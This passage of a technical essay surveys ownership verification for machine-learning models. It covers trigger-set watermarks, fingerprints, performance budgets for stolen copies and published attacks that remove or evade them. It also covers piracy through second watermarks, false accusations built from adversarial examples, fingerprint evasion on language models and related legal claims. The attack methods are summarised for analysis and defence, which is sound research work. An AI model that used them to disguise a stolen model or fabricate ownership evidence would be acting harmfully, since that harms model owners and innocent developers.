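A related argument, in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, is that a perfect classifier has no room for an unrelated mark on ordinary-looking inputs. Ten equally common labels can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information, and a perfect classifier uses all of it to identify the object. In an experiment with 250 rotated pictures from one class, assigning them all the same wrong label reduced the classifier's overall accuracy from 93.8 to 82.5 per cent. Assigning random labels reduced it only to 91.6 per cent, but far less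 of that mark survived distillation. Owners therefore have to choose between a mark that survives distillation better and the random labels that make the trigger-set calculation reliable.

The paper's alternative, TOPMark, puts the mark in the probabilities of the most likely labels. It recognised 99.5 per cent of copies on average and reduced performance by at most 0.3 per cent. The researchers consider this practical because some commercial services already return such probabilities. A plagiarist, however, could return only the top label.

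*DAWN* falls between requiring suspects to disclose their model and relying on queries alone. The owner publishes dated cryptographic commitments to the original model and to the secret mistakes given to each customer. A trusted judge later sends the relevant inputs to the suspect's service and counts the matches. A suspect who loses can contest the result by giving the judge their model in confidence. The judge then checks that this model gives the same answers as the service and that the suspect committed to it before the owner committed to theirs.

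These rules give a suspect with an older model a reason to disclose it voluntarily. They provide no defence for an innocent developer whose model is newer than the owner's or who never published a commitment. That developer would have to rely on the query test not producing a false match.

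## How much performance the copy must keep

Setting all of a stolen model's weights to zero would defeat every ownership test by erasing the watermark and fingerprints, but it would also make the model useless. The condition t ≈ t′ in the IBM formulation excludes this case, because an attack on the evidence counts only if the copy still works nearly as well as the original.

### The performance budget

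With a performance budget of ε, the suspect succeeds if both of these conditions hold:

performance(m′) ≥ performance(m) − ε

the ownership test fails on m′

Suppose the owner's vehicle classifier labels 92 per cent of photographs correctly, and the rival's disguised copy labels 88 per cent correctly and escapes the ownership test. If the copy may lose up to 5 percentage points of accuracy, it needs at least 87 per cent, so the disguise has worked. If it may lose only 2 points, it needs at least 90 per cent, so the same copy counts as a failed attack.

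The choice of budget can therefore decide whether a watermark looks robust. In this invented example, the owner has 30 trigger pictures and needs 15 matches to identify a copy:

| Changes to the stolen copy | Accuracy | Matches | Result if ε = 2 points | Result if ε = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 30 | Identified | Identified |
| Light | 91% | 24 | Identified | Identified |
| Moderate | 88% | 5 | Fails, too inaccurate | Escapes |
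| Heavy | 70% | 3 | Fails, too inaccurate | Fails, too inaccurate |

A researcher who chose a budget of 2 points would report that the watermark survived every attack that counts, while one who chose 5 would report that an attack had broken it. Watermark designers have a reason to prefer the smaller budget. If they publish the accuracy and matches for every attack, as in the table, readers can apply their own budget.

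A four-point loss of accuracy also matters more when the original model is more accurate. A drop from 92 to 88 per cent raises the number of mistakes in 100 photographs from 8 to 12, while a drop from 99 to 95 per cent raises it from 1 to 5, which customers are much more likely to notice.

The verifier has to estimate both accuracies from samples. If they test each service on its own set of 1,000 photographs, the measured gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a true gap of 4 points could easily be measured as 2 or 6. This is too imprecise for a limit of 2 points. With 10,000 photographs each, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points.

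The formula sets a minimum for the copy's performance but no maximum. Read literally, t ≈ t′ would exclude a copy that works much better than the original, although a thief who improves a stolen model gains even more. Derived models often outperform their originals. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company openly built by further training another model, Kimi K3. SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of four benchmarks.

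### Theft has to cost less than training

A thief also needs the whole operation to be worthwhile:

cost of getting the model + cost of disguising it < cost of training an equally good one

If training a vehicle classifier costs $100,000, stealing one costs $20,000 and disguising it costs $5,000, a rival saves $75,000 by stealing. But if the only way to remove the watermark is to collect new photographs and train a new network for $90,000, theft costs $110,000, and the rival would do better to train a model honestly. A watermark can therefore deter theft without being impossible to remove. The risk of being caught also adds to the thief's expected costs.

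In *SoK*, a systematic study of watermarks for image classifiers, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured the copy's performance separately from the resources the attack used. They call an attack effective if the copy keeps high accuracy and loses the watermark, and efficient if the attack uses few resources compared with training from scratch. An attack can be effective but not efficient, as in the $110,000 example.

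The cost of training depends on the suspect. A company without labelled photographs may be unable to train a good classifier at any reasonable price, while one with data and idle processors could do it cheaply. Instead of stealing a language model, a suspect may only need to improve a free open one.

A copy's value also depends on the free alternatives, which a comparison of m′ with m alone leaves out. If a public classifier gets 89 per cent of photographs right, a stolen copy that gets 88 per cent right has little value, even if it is within the 5-point budget. A copy at 85 per cent is outside the budget but may be well worth having when the best public classifier gets only 70 per cent right.

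### What the 2021 tests found for image classifiers

Two large studies from 2021 tested existing watermarks against attackers who had to keep the model useful. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the copy lost no more than 5 points of accuracy.

Lee and colleagues tested 11 trigger-set schemes, including three from the IBM group, one from Adi and colleagues, and DeepSigns. The schemes differ mainly in how the owner makes the secret pictures, for example by writing on ordinary pictures, adding noise to them or using abstract images. The team put each watermark into classifiers for five datasets (one of handwritten digits, one of traffic signs and three of small photographs), which gave them 55 models.

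The attacker in these tests has the stolen weights and half of the test set, but not the owner's training data or trigger set of secret pictures. For CIFAR-10, half the test set is 5,000 pictures, a tenth the size of the training set. A non-adaptive attacker knows that the model has a watermark but not which kind. An adaptive attacker also knows how the owner's scheme makes its trigger pictures, and can use similar ones to try to remove the copy's learned response to the real ones.

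Lee and colleagues tried three attacks that produce a changed model. After non-adaptive fine-tuning, 19 of the 55 models gave fewer than 10 per cent of their secret answers, and 36 gave fewer than 80 per cent. When the attacker trained a new network on the stolen model's answers, the figures were 16 and 26. Pruning was much weaker and took only seven models below 80 per cent. The study also covered suspects who screen out trigger pictures and attackers who claim the model as their own.

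The 10 and 80 per cent figures differ so much that "the ownership test fails" needs a definition too. A copy that gives 18 of 30 secret answers falls below the 80 per cent threshold. But if the owner drew the 30 answers at random from ten labels, an innocent model would match 18 or more only about three times in 100 billion, so the owner would still have excellent evidence. The 80 per cent threshold therefore overstates how many watermarks the attacks made useless, and the 10 per cent threshold may too for models with many labels.

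Training a new network usually removed more of the watermark than fine-tuning did. But for the two datasets with the most labels, the new networks lost so much accuracy that Lee and colleagues judged the attack ineffective. An attacker with more data might have kept more accuracy, so the watermark's apparent strength is partly due to the attacker's limited data.

Adaptive attacks did better against some schemes that had seemed strong. One of the IBM group's schemes uses trigger pictures unrelated to the classifier's task. After non-adaptive fine-tuning, its models still produced more than 92 per cent of their secret answers on all five datasets. Adaptive fine-tuning weakened the mark on four of the datasets, but the traffic-sign classifier still produced 99.8 per cent of its secret answers. Lee and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning data and reduced that figure to zero without losing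 accuracy.

Each of the 11 schemes failed against at least two kinds of non-adaptive attack, and the adaptive attacks broke all of them. But not every attack removed the watermark from every model. When an adaptive attacker trained a new network on the answers of the traffic-sign classifier just described, the new network still gave all the secret answers.

The extra preparation for an adaptive attack took 3 to 12 minutes per label, or at most two hours for a classifier with ten labels. That would be little time compared with training a large model, but a ten-label classifier of small pictures itself takes only hours to train. These experiments are therefore better evidence about accuracy than about the time and computation an attack requires.

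Lukas and colleagues also tested 11 schemes, many of them the same. They added DAWN and some watermarks that the verifier reads from the weights, including the first one, from 2017. They used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training images and 1,000 labels.

Lukas and colleagues treated each contest between a watermark and an attack as a game in which the owner chooses the watermark's settings and the attacker chooses the attack's. A scheme is robust if the owner can find settings at which no attack removes the mark and keeps the model accurate. None of the 11 schemes met this standard. No single published attack removed every watermark, but they found combinations of attacks that did, while keeping accuracy high.

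Many of the original claims were vague about the attacker. For seven of the 11 schemes, the designers did not say whether robustness covered surrogates as well as altered copies. For one scheme, they assumed a limit on the attacker's computing time, and for the other three, they claimed their watermarks would withstand any removal attack.

### Newer tests on language models

These results are five years old and concern image classifiers. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), further fine-tuning was long the main test of whether a language model's fingerprint was robust, and researchers later added quantisation, pruning and merging. Honest developers make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, so a fingerprint that survives them may still fail against someone trying to remove it.

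Nasery and colleagues, who evaded every query for eight of ten language-model fingerprints, also measured how much performance the suspect model lost as a result. They used its average accuracy, relative to the unaltered model, on four benchmarks covering instruction following, school maths, graduate-level science and trivia.

How much performance the suspect lost depended on how the verifier compared replies. One fingerprint method trains the model to answer a secret question with a secret text. When the verifier looked for that text only at the start of the reply, the suspect could evade the test every time without making the service less useful. When the verifier accepted the text anywhere in the reply, the suspect had to interfere with more of the model's output, and performance fell further. An attack that interfered only where the model gave its words unusually high probability recovered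 the lost performance and still evaded the test. A better test can therefore make the suspect give up more performance, but only until someone finds a more precise attack.

When performance is measured also matters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of antidistillation sampling, a defence in which a provider alters its model's answers to make them worse training material. At three strengths, it reduced the performance of the provider's own model by 10, 30 and 86 per cent.

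Students trained on the altered answers did worse at first than a student trained on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a student trained with reinforcement learning but no distillation, so the altered answers had still helped them. An evaluator who tested these students right after distillation might have placed them outside the performance budget and concluded that the defence worked.

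The strongest setting did limit the student's performance after reinforcement learning, but mainly because it made the provider's own answers so bad. Providers can accept only a limited loss of performance, since paying customers receive the altered answers too. The researchers thought that even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a real service. Their student had only half a billion weights and they tested it on maths questions, so the effect may differ in size for larger models and other tasks.

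One reason that early scores mislead is that ordinary accuracy gives a model a single attempt at each question. Suppose model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40 per cent chance of solving any question on each attempt. With one attempt, A scores 50 per cent and B scores 40. With ten independent attempts, A still solves 50 per cent, but B solves

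1 − (1 − 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 99 per cent

B is the better starting point despite its lower score, because reinforcement learning can make its successful answers more likely. In the experiments, distillation raised the share of questions a model could solve at least once in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning alone usually improved single-attempt accuracy more than distillation alone, and using both in sequence gave the best accuracy.

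### Why one score is not enough

A vehicle classifier performs one task, so its accuracy measures most of what a customer pays for. A general-purpose language model may write programs, translate contracts and answer medical questions, and a copy can match the original at one of these tasks but be much worse at another.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. A model trained on full reasoning traces scored 80.4 per cent, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The difference of 8.6 points, or 43 problems, has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the choice of problems alone is unlikely to explain it.

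With a budget of 5 points, the model trained on traces would count as a successful copy of any original that scored up to 85.4 per cent, and the one trained on summaries would count for originals that scored up to 76.8 per cent. If the original scored between those two figures, hiding the traces would turn a successful copy into a failed one, at least on this benchmark. The scores measure only how well the models fix software.

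OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, contains a similar result. O'Shei reports that students trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. Both comparisons may underestimate what a copier can do with summaries. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, students trained on reasoning rebuilt from summaries did about as well as those trained on the full traces.

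The White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but do not reproduce their full performance. Such models would not count as successful thefts if the copy must keep full performance, even if they took customers from the owner. If selected benchmarks are enough, the suspect could meet the requirement by choosing benchmarks on which the copy does well.

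Scores for two commercial models show how much the choice can matter. They come from Cognition's comparison of its own SWE-2 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which has nothing to do with an accusation of copying:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 50.9% | −0.9 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 67.4% | +5.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 91.4% | +1.4 points |
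| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 55.8% | −28.5 points |

If Fable 5.1 were the original and SWE-2 the suspect model, SWE-2 would easily stay within a 5-point budget on three of these benchmarks and exceed it by more than 23 points on the fourth. All four test programming or closely related work, so the differences could be even larger across a wider range of tasks.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a poor test of how much performance a copy keeps, partly because strong models score near the top of it, so a weak copy can look complete. Six of the seven models in Cognition's comparison scored between 88.3 and 92.8 per cent on it. The same six ranged from 20.3 to 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.

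Harder versions of a benchmark can have the same effect even where the old scores were far below the maximum. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks from more software projects, with reference solutions that change 89 per cent more lines of code on average. SWE-2 was 4.6 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1, just inside a 5-point budget. On version 2.0 it scored 23.9 per cent against 45.5, a gap of 21.6 points. Cognition makes both the benchmark and SWE-2, but SWE-2 lost the most ground of the six models compared, so the result does not look like self-promotion.

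A fairer condition for general-purpose models would set a budget for each task i that matters:

performanceᵢ(m′) ≥ performanceᵢ(m) − εᵢ

The list of tasks should reflect what the suspect sells. Someone who copies a model to offer a coding assistant doesn't need the copy to keep its knowledge of poetry, so an average over all tasks would understate how much they gained. Averages can also hide a serious loss. A copy that keeps the original's full performance on three of four equally weighted benchmarks and 80 per cent on the fourth averages 95 per cent, the same as a copy that loses 5 per cent on each.

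These scores do not measure price or safeguards, which matter to customers and the public. Cognition says that SWE-2 costs 64 per cent less than Fable 5.1 for nearly the same FrontierCode 1.1 score, and a copy could likewise compete on price despite being somewhat less capable. Anthropic's main concern is that distillers have released models close to the frontier without comparable safeguards. A copy without the original's safeguards could meet every performance requirement and still be considerably more dangerous than the original.

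Close scores are also weak evidence that one model came from another, so a verifier looks at fidelity instead. Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 come from different developers but scored 47.6, 47.5 and 47.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1.

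## Mistaken and dishonest accusations

Most early threat models, like the IBM formulation, assume an honest owner, so a match between m and m′ can only count against the suspect. This requires that only the owner can show a working watermark in the model, but a thief can add a second watermark to a stolen model. Innocent models must also not respond to the owner's watermark, and a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that other people's models will match.

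### A second watermark in a stolen model

An owner can add a trigger-set watermark to a model by fine-tuning it, and a thief who has the weights can add another in the same way. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* calls adding this second watermark piracy. The model then gives the answers each party chose for its secret trigger inputs, so a judge who only runs the two watermark tests cannot tell whose model it is.

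The researchers tried this on watermarks designed by Adi and colleagues and by the IBM group. The thief in their experiments had the marked model and 5,000 of the original training pictures, and needed at most ten rounds of training:

| Task | Adi: accuracy before and after | Adi: owner's and thief's answers given | IBM: accuracy before and after | IBM: owner's and thief's answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
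| Handwritten digits | 98.5%, 97.4% | 49%, 93% | 98.6%, 98.5% | 100%, 100% |
| Faces | 98.4%, 95.4% | 53%, 98% | 98.4%, 98.1% | 83%, 100% |
| Traffic signs | 96.0%, 95.7% | 98%, 98% | 96.1%, 96.0% | 100%, 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7%, 84.0% | 98%, 98% | 86.0%, 85.6% | 100%, 100% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 3 points, so a thief willing to lose 5 points would have succeeded every time. In three cases the thief's mark also displaced part of the owner's.

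Adi and colleagues argued that a judge could fine-tune the disputed model and see whose watermark survived, because the owner's should last longer. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* repeated their experiment and found the opposite. On three of the tasks, the fine-tuned models still gave 82 per cent of the thief's answers on average but only 57 per cent of the owner's, so a judge using this test would have sided with the thief.

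A dated commitment is a more reliable way to settle the dispute:

1. Before releasing the model, the owner puts together the weights, the secret pictures, their assigned answers and the owner's name, and computes a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string that fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The owner publishes the string somewhere that records the date.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the original material. The judge checks that it fits the string and then runs the test.

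A thief cannot commit to a model before stealing it, so the owner's commitment should have the earlier date. But the thief's date could be earlier if the owner had not committed to the model before the theft. For example, an employee who leaked an unreleased model could register it first. Liu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing model with a dated commitment.

Another approach is to train the model so that adding a second watermark ruins it. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* proposes that the owner train the model from the start to ignore a certain pattern of extremely bright and dark pixels, and to give an assigned label when a picture contains the inverse pattern. The model learns this together with its main task, so forcing in a second pattern disrupts both. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Restoring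 accuracy took about ten times as much training as building a new model with the thief's mark. Owners cannot add this watermark to a model they have already trained.

### Evidence that innocent models also match

Dated commitments do not stop an accuser who prepares false evidence in advance. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe uses adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These often transfer, so a picture altered to fool one classifier also fools others trained for the same task.

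Suppose the owner of the vehicle classifier alters 100 photographs of buses so that several of its own classifiers label them "van". In January it commits to these photographs as its trigger set. In June a rival trains a classifier without copying the owner's, and this classifier also labels most of the photographs "van". The commitment is genuine and predates the rival's model, so the judge finds nothing wrong with it.

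Liu and colleagues tested six schemes: DAWN, EWE, dataset inference, a fingerprint by Lukas and two colleagues, a watermark by Adi and colleagues, and a watermark by Li, Hu and colleagues. EWE ties the watermark to features that the model needs for its main task. The watermark by Li, Hu and colleagues, described in *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019), uses a secret encoder to make trigger pictures that look almost ordinary. They had considered fraudulent claims and reported that their watermark resisted them.

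The results depend on the match rate a judge requires. A mixed threshold averages the rates of known innocent models and known copies, while a strict one uses the lowest rate among the known copies. In this test on CIFAR-10, the accuser's and suspect's models had different architectures and training pictures:

| Scheme | Innocent model's match rate | Mixed threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
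| Adi and colleagues | 94.3% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| EWE | 69.3% | 32.9% | 64.0% |
| Li, Hu and colleagues | 94.3% | 61.5% | 100% |
| DAWN | 69.3% | 38.5% | 76.0% |
| Fingerprint by Lukas and two colleagues | 94.3% | 57.5% | 87.0% |
| Dataset inference (a score, not a match rate) | 100 | 81.4 | 72.8 |

False claims succeeded at the mixed threshold against all six schemes, both in the test shown here and in tests on ten classes of ImageNet pictures. The scheme by Li, Hu and colleagues withstood them at the strict threshold on both datasets, but only because that threshold required a perfect match, so a thief could escape detection by changing a single answer. DAWN also withstood them at the strict threshold in the test shown, but not in the others.

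The attack also worked on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, although Liu and colleagues had not seen its weights or training data. Rekognition gave the accuser's answer for about 68 of 100 altered face pictures, enough to pass even the strict thresholds, though the task had only two labels, which makes agreement easier. Under dataset inference, Rekognition's score rose from 0 with honest evidence to 99.9 with altered pictures.

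Once the accuser had trained a few classifiers to practise on, preparing the evidence took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor. The accuser's own model could also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75 per cent accuracy beat every mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3 per cent accuracy. But the accuser needs data similar to the suspect's, so it may be harder to falsely accuse the owner of a model trained on rare or private data.

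Some language-model fingerprints have the same weakness, even when the verifier has both models' weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, searched for an input that would make Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5 look alike under a fingerprint called HuRef, and raised their measured similarity from 28 to 95 per cent. Under another fingerprint, REEF, seven models unrelated to Llama 2 scored between 0.19 and 0.68, depending on the public dataset used as input. Fine-tuned and pruned versions of Llama 2 scored at least 0.93, so an accuser who picked a favourable dataset would succeed only if the judge set a low threshold.

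### Limiting what the accuser can choose

False claims become harder when the accuser has less control over the inputs, the expected answers or the rule for comparing models.

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent the accuser from choosing which reply to expect for each question. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short replies. A hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable but repeatable number, then picks a reply for each question, using all ten questions and the full list of replies as input. An accuser who rewords one question to steer an innocent model towards the expected reply therefore changes the expected replies to all ten.

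The owner fine-tunes the model to give the assigned replies, and two correct ones out of ten are enough to prove ownership. If an innocent model has a one in 1,000 chance of giving each reply, it passes with probability

P = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about 4.5 in 100,000. This applies to a single set of questions. An accuser who tried new sets on an innocent model after its release would need about 22,000 on average to find one that passed by luck, which is feasible for a computer. The owner should therefore also publish a dated commitment to the questions. Hashing doesn't prevent piracy, since a thief can fine-tune a second set of replies into the model. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by looking for each party's fingerprint in the earliest public version.

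Small details can undo this protection. DAWN uses a secret key to choose its wrong labels, but it treats slightly altered pictures as the same picture so that a copier can't find the marked queries by sending near-duplicates and comparing the answers. Liu and colleagues exploited this tolerance, and over 88 per cent of their altered pictures kept the label that DAWN had assigned to the originals.

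An accuser may also be able to fit the comparison rule to an innocent model. In dataset inference, for example, the accuser supplies a small trained model that produces the score. TOPMark, the watermark from *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, prevents this by using a fixed rule with no trainable parts.

Some fingerprints only check whether two models give similar outputs. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, fooled them with pictures so easy that most competent classifiers label them correctly with high confidence. In one test on dog breeds, this reduced the distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. Their remedy is to make the outputs match a signature the owner registered in advance. They report that it stopped every false claim they tried and raised no false alarms on independent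 models.

A judge could also control the inputs. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, the owner uses a private key to sign a text containing their name and the date, and hash functions turn the signature into the watermark pattern. A trusted authority later checks the signature, regenerates the pattern and tests it on pictures that the authority prepares. Liu and colleagues argue, without testing it, that their attack extends to this scheme. The attack seems less likely to work here because the accuser cannot alter the test pictures.

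Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could choose the trigger set for ordinary watermarks. Every owner would then have to involve the judge whenever they released a model, even though few models end up in a dispute. For most fingerprints, the judge would need to choose inputs only once a dispute began. Having the judge choose does not work for DAWN, whose inputs come from customers, or for dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand.

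A judge could instead train several independent models and reject any evidence that also matches them. An accuser who brings many disputes might learn to evade this check, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or making them costly. The check also depends on dated commitments. Without them, an accuser can alter pictures to fool the suspect's model but not the judge's, and the check will not reject this false evidence.

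Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of crafted inputs by computing their fingerprint from the weights alone, which requires access to both models.

Developers can also protect themselves by training on adversarial examples. In a test by Liu and colleagues, this reduced an innocent model's match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 per cent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent. Training took 3 to 30 times longer. The reduced match rate would still exceed the mixed threshold of 29 per cent for the watermark by Adi and colleagues.

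Many of these remedies need a third party whom both sides trust. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2021) describes a notary who issues each owner's watermark key with the date built in, so a thief who later adds a second watermark cannot get an earlier date. But the proof convinces only people who trust the notary, and a break-in at the notary would put every case at risk.

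Li, Wang and Liew also propose having many independent parties run the test and vote. But this reveals the evidence to more people, and a suspect who obtains it can train the model to stop giving the secret answers. They suggest adding several watermarks and revealing only one in each dispute.

### Innocent models trained on similar data

An honest owner can also accuse the wrong company. Dataset inference checks whether a suspect's model is harder to push into mistakes on the owner's private training data than on public data. It treats a clear difference as a sign that the suspect's model came from the owner's.

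Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, randomly divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in half and trained a model on each half, so the second model never used the first one's pictures. Yet with ten of the first owner's private pictures, dataset inference classed the second model as stolen, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. The same experiment on CIFAR-100 gave a p-value of about 0.01. Using more private pictures strengthened the false result.

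The original evaluation missed this problem because its innocent model had been trained on the same public pictures that the test used for comparison. Training made that model's predictions on those pictures hold up when the pictures were altered, so the private pictures did not stand out. Szyller and colleagues tried more comparison data and a larger scoring model, but the false accusations remained.

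In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, an innocent model scored as high as 90 under dataset inference with honest evidence, while one known copy scored only 72.8, so no threshold could have classified both correctly.

Two companies may have similar data for innocent reasons. Szyller and colleagues give the example of a vendor that generates separate synthetic data for each client from the same source. In the vehicle classifier example, the rival could have photographed traffic in the same cities as the owner.

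A test for distillation can try to allow for this by estimating how innocent models behave. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some comparison models on the original's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measure how well the suspect predicts the original's reasoning and convert the result into a p-value. In a small study with Qwen2.5-7B as the original, the test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 0.02. But a rival that learned to reason from some other model might predict the original's reasoning better than the innocent comparison models do, which would make the p-value too low.

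### How many innocent services a test accuses

Even an accurate false-positive rate can be misleading when an owner tests many services. As with Stemma, a 1 per cent false-positive rate means about ten false matches among 1,000 independent services. If the owner also tests ten real copies, and the test detects 90 per cent of copies, the owner gets about 19 matches, more than half of them from innocent services.

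More generally, if a share π of the tested services are copies, the test detects a share s of copies, and its false-positive rate is α, then

P(copy | match) = sπ / (sπ + α(1 − π))

In the example, π is about 0.0099, s is 0.9 and α is 0.01, so a match has about a 47 per cent chance of being right. If the owner instead tests one rival whose account activity already makes copying as likely as not, π is 0.5 and the chance rises to about 99 per cent. A judge should therefore ask how the owner found the suspect and how many other services the owner tested first.

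An owner who tests 1,000 innocent services and wants at most a 1 per cent chance of accusing any of them falsely needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000. The rate calculated by Russinovich and colleagues would give about a 4 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. Chen and Du's significance level of 0.02 would produce about 20 false accusations on average.

If a second test also has a 1 per cent false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first test's, the expected number of innocent services that match falls from ten on the first test to 0.1 on both. But if a service matched because it had similar training data, another test that depends on the data may also match it wrongly.

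### Derivation and unlawful acquisition

A correct match still doesn't show how the suspect obtained the model or whether they had permission. If Huawei did build Pangu on Qwen, for instance, Qwen's licence allowed it to reuse the weights. The legal claims that an owner might bring ask different questions:

| Claim | What the owner has to show | Why a match may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | The owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the suspect acquired, used or disclosed it wrongfully | The suspect may have learned it by lawful testing |
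| Breach of contract | The suspect agreed to terms and broke them | The suspect may have bought the answers from a broker and never accepted the owner's terms |
| Copyright | The suspect copied content that copyright protects | The copied material may not qualify for protection |

How a model was copied matters most in a trade-secret claim. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act counts theft, bribery and misrepresentation as improper means, but not reverse engineering or independent development. Someone who distilled a model through accounts opened under false names is therefore in a weaker position than someone who used an ordinary account. Public access to individual answers may not be a complete defence. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which did not involve a neural network, a US appeals court held that taking enough publicly available insurance quotes could amount to misappropriating the database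 behind them.

A judge upheld Linwei Ding's trade-secret convictions in August 2026. The convictions concerned documents, so they do not settle how the law treats copied weights or distilled answers.

A contract claim depends on consent and may not require a derived model. If a provider's terms forbid resale, a customer who resells access has broken them even if nobody trains on the answers. But a company that trains on transcripts from a broker may have a model that clearly derives from the owner's and no contract with the owner.

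A copyright claim depends on what the suspect copied. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. This makes it hard to claim copyright in answers that a model generated without creative input from a person. Weights raise a similar difficulty because a training program calculates them, although people choose the architecture, data and settings.

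The White House memorandum of April 2026 did not change these legal tests. According to Uren, the White House promised to help develop best practices against distillation and to "explore a range of measures" to hold those responsible accountable. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments.
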